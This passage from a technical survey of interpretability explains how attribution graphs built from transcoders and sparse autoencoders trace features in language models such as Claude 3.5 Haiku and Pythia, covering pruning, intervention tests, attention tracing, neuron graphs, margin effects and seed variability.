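In the toy transcoder graph, the Paris logit receives 2 from T and 0.6 from B, so their shares are 77% and 23%. T's only incoming edge is from "France", so "France" also has an influence of 77%, although its direct attribution to the logit is zero.

By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Stricter pruning had the following effect on the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

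| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This completeness score is the share of the inputs to influential nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, counting pruned nodes as errors. It differs from the completeness score that Marks and colleagues use. A stricter replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. Longer paths can lower this score because they have more places where an error can enter. On one example, cross-layer and ordinary transcoders had similar completeness scores before pruning (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

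Unlike in sparse feature circuits, the error nodes here have no incoming edges, since the local replacement model treats them as constants, so a path traced back to one ends there. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal.

### From Dallas to Austin

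In a companion paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers grouped features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand and found two main paths:

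- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also activate "say Austin" features.

The "say Austin" features then raise the logit of "Austin" directly. A vocabulary projection identifies features like these well, but projecting a late feature would miss the "Texas" step. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

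The researchers then suppressed one supernode at a time in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation.

| Suppressed supernode | Other features | Output |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes | other state capitals |
| "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" barely changes | |
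| "say a capital" | | words that aren't capitals |

They also suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the same prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". The lens swaps on two-step questions give the same kind of evidence from a different set of directions. Some swaps with places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that the features for those places fit less naturally into this circuit.

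Addition is a harder test because one can check what a feature does on every possible pair of numbers. For "36+59", the graph has one pathway for the last digits and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected from the graph. Suppressing the feature for 9 instead gave 91. If the model had replaced the suppressed digit with the other number's last digit, the two answers would have been 98 and 92, so that explanation fits the first result but not the second.

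Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successful ones. These examples show that the mechanisms they describe exist, but not how common they are.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Some of these experiments are weaker evidence for the graph than they appear. If attention stays frozen and the intervention covers all the layers up to the target, suppressing the "Dallas" feature must weaken the "Texas" feature by the amount on the edge, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Only the resulting changes in later features and in the output test the graph. The researchers also often tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

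Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. They ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigns. The rank correlation was 0.72. A feature's influence through all paths also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge to the logits did, and both were better predictors than its activation.

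The size of the effects was harder to predict. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement model and in the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The errors compounded with every layer. So a graph is a fairly good guide to which features matter, but it doesn't reliably predict how much changing a feature many layers back will move the output.

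Training the transcoders to repeat this on an open model takes a lot of compute. The estimated time on an H100 GPU is roughly 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 210 hours for the 2B model. Once the transcoders are trained, making a graph is straightforward, and Anthropic released a library for this in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

### Connections that hold on every prompt

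An attribution graph describes one prompt. To find connections that hold in general, one can drop attention from the calculation and take the dot product of the later feature's encoder direction with the earlier feature's decoder direction. This is W = EJD with J equal to the identity matrix, and it can be computed without a prompt.

The trouble is that millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs have a large dot product by accident. Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the largest positive weights, a good share connect features that never fire together, so the connection does nothing in practice. They reduce this interference by weighting each connection by how strongly the two features are active together:

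V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here V_st is the dot product for the earlier feature s and the later feature t. The largest connections that remain after the correction make much more sense. But if one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so the correction removes a connection that matters.

### Explaining where attention looks

Attribution graphs that freeze attention patterns leave out how the model computed those patterns, which is sometimes the important part. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph explains this by an edge from the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another. Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options, but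 doesn't show how the model determined that B was right.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. Before softmax, an attention head's match score is a product of the state at the query position and the state at the key position. If both states are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (d_i · W_QK d_j) + terms with biases and reconstruction errors

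Feature i is at the query position, feature j is at the key position, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Liu and Deng used similar products across a whole dictionary to look for query specialists. Here, the products cover only the features active on the prompt.

Interpreting an edge also requires knowing which attention heads carry it. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features, so Kamath and colleagues returned to SAEs on the residual stream of every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then splits into one term per head, plus the parts that pass through the MLP and the residual stream. However, edges through an MLP are no longer linear, and that linearity was the original reason for using transcoders.

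In the "Aunt Sally" example, an early set of heads copies the information that the previous word was "Aunt" onto the word "Sally". Later heads match features at the second "Aunt" with a feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally". The researchers had to remove that feature from the key side of the relevant heads, about 3–10% of all heads, before the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate for the removal.

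The model's answer to the multiple-choice prompt depended on "correct answer" features at the correct option, which certain attention heads attend to. Weakening these features there and adding them at another option changed the model's answer.

Explaining a head's match score for a position doesn't fully explain its attention to that position, because softmax makes the attention depend on the scores of the other positions too. A position can get high attention because its own score is high or because something lowers the others, and so far people have to look for the second case by hand.

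### Neurons as nodes

A graph can also use the model's own neurons, which requires no trained dictionary and introduces no reconstruction errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for this approach, contrary to Marks and colleagues, who found that neuron circuits had to be many times larger than feature circuits.

That comparison put neurons at a greater disadvantage than it seems, because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate, including those of the residual stream and the attention outputs, where nothing marks individual coordinates as meaningful units. A circuit of MLP neurons, taken just after the nonlinear function, would make a fairer comparison. Ameisen and colleagues tested MLP neurons, ignoring weak activations, and found that both kinds of transcoder did better on all their measures. Still, they expected graphs of raw neurons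 to yield plenty of insights.

The size of a neuron graph may be a bigger obstacle. According to inneratom-ai, a large model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons per token, whereas the transcoder for Haiku averages 235 active features per token. A neuron graph therefore needs much more pruning, although far fewer neurons may matter to any one prediction.

### When a small change switches features on or off

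All these graphs contain only features that were active on the original prompt, but an intervention can activate others. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens with TopK SAEs. The public SAEs for Pythia-70M keep only the 16 highest-scoring of 32,768 features. Many features score just below the cutoff, so a small change can move one into the top 16 and displace another.

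Zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74–89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. The features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in activations. A feature that enters jumps from zero to about the cutoff, even if its score barely changed.

The usual graph (Li's "standard graph") adds the predicted changes to the features that were already active and leaves all others at zero. Li's "margin graph" adds the predicted changes to the score of every feature, active or not, and then reapplies the selection rule. A feature's margin is how far its score has to move before an active feature becomes inactive, or an inactive one becomes active.

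Feature D shows the difference with a ReLU rule. The edge from A is 4, so the standard graph predicts that zeroing A changes D's activation by −4. D's activation can't fall that far, because it starts at 1.6 and can't go below 0. The margin graph predicts a score of 1.6 − 4 = −2.4, which the ReLU turns into an activation of 0, a change of −1.6. The true score is −0.4, not −2.4, but the predicted activation is still correct because the ReLU turns any negative score into 0.

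Li compared both graphs with exact reruns of the model. The table gives each graph's median error when one feature is set to zero, as a fraction of the true change, so predicting no change would give an error of 1.

| SAEs | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2, TopK | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
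| Pythia-70M (deduplicated), layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The last row shows that most of the problem comes from the jumps in TopK. ReLU features also switch on and off, but gradually. JumpReLU, which *Circuit Tracing* and many public SAEs use, also makes features jump at a threshold. Li did not test it, so how much the standard graph loses with JumpReLU is an open question.

When Li ablated all 16 active features at once on the first pair, the margin graph's error rose to 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. The margin graph is also usually slower than rerunning the block. For 48 interventions at one position, it took 10.3 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, while rerunning took 2.9.

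### Better activations, worse predictions of the output

More accurate activations do not always give more accurate predictions of the model's output. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement with the first pair in the table. Li put each graph's predicted activations back into the model at the later layer, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting change in the logit difference between the two verb forms with the actual change. The average error was 0.146 logits for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

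The cause is the reconstruction error. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions have scores near a cutoff of 1, and a tiny change in the hidden state makes one replace the other. The SAE's reconstruction then jumps by a vector of length √2, about 1.41. In a real run, the reconstruction error shifts by nearly the same amount in the opposite direction and cancels the jump. Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so the jump reached the output.

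Such a switch changes which features are active in the SAE, but mostly doesn't correspond to an event in the model itself. It is therefore better to skip the later SAE when predicting an output. The same is true of longer chains. When Li predicted activations two blocks later through the intermediate features, the error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Following the change through the residual stream, without converting it to features halfway, gave an error of 0.053.

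This is a problem when multiplying edges between SAE features along a path without including the error nodes. It is less of a problem in transcoder graphs, where a feature's effect reaches later layers directly through the residual stream, but the constant error terms there could hide a similar cancellation.

### Graphs from different training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starting points learn partly different features, so their graphs differ too. It is therefore unclear how much of a graph describes the model rather than the SAE's dictionary.

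Li trained SAEs for Pythia-70M from six random seeds and tried to rebuild the graph of one from another. Matching each feature with at most one counterpart recovered only 22% of the graph, measured by the squares of its entries. Li then wrote each feature of SAE 1 as a combination of a few features of SAE 2. If D₁ = D₂M and E₁ = NE₂, where M and N hold the weights of these combinations, then

W₁ = E₁ J D₁ = N E₂ J D₂ M = N W₂ M

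The model's Jacobian J is the same in both graphs, so if the combinations were exact, the graphs would contain the same information. In practice, the combinations recovered 57% of the full graph and 85% of the part connecting features that were active in SAE 1.

That 85% fell to 47% when the graph of SAE 2 included only its own active features, as published graphs do. Most of the loss came from features just below the activation cutoff. Restoring the highest-scoring tenth of the inactive features recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. The loss was nearly as large for two SAEs with the same initialization but a different order of training data, so the choice of seed is not the only cause.

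A missing node in an attribution graph is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. Another training run might have put the same feature just above the cutoff, or split its role among several others. Supernodes may help, since a group of related features is more likely to reappear than any one of them. Li's experiments did not test this, as they compared single features.
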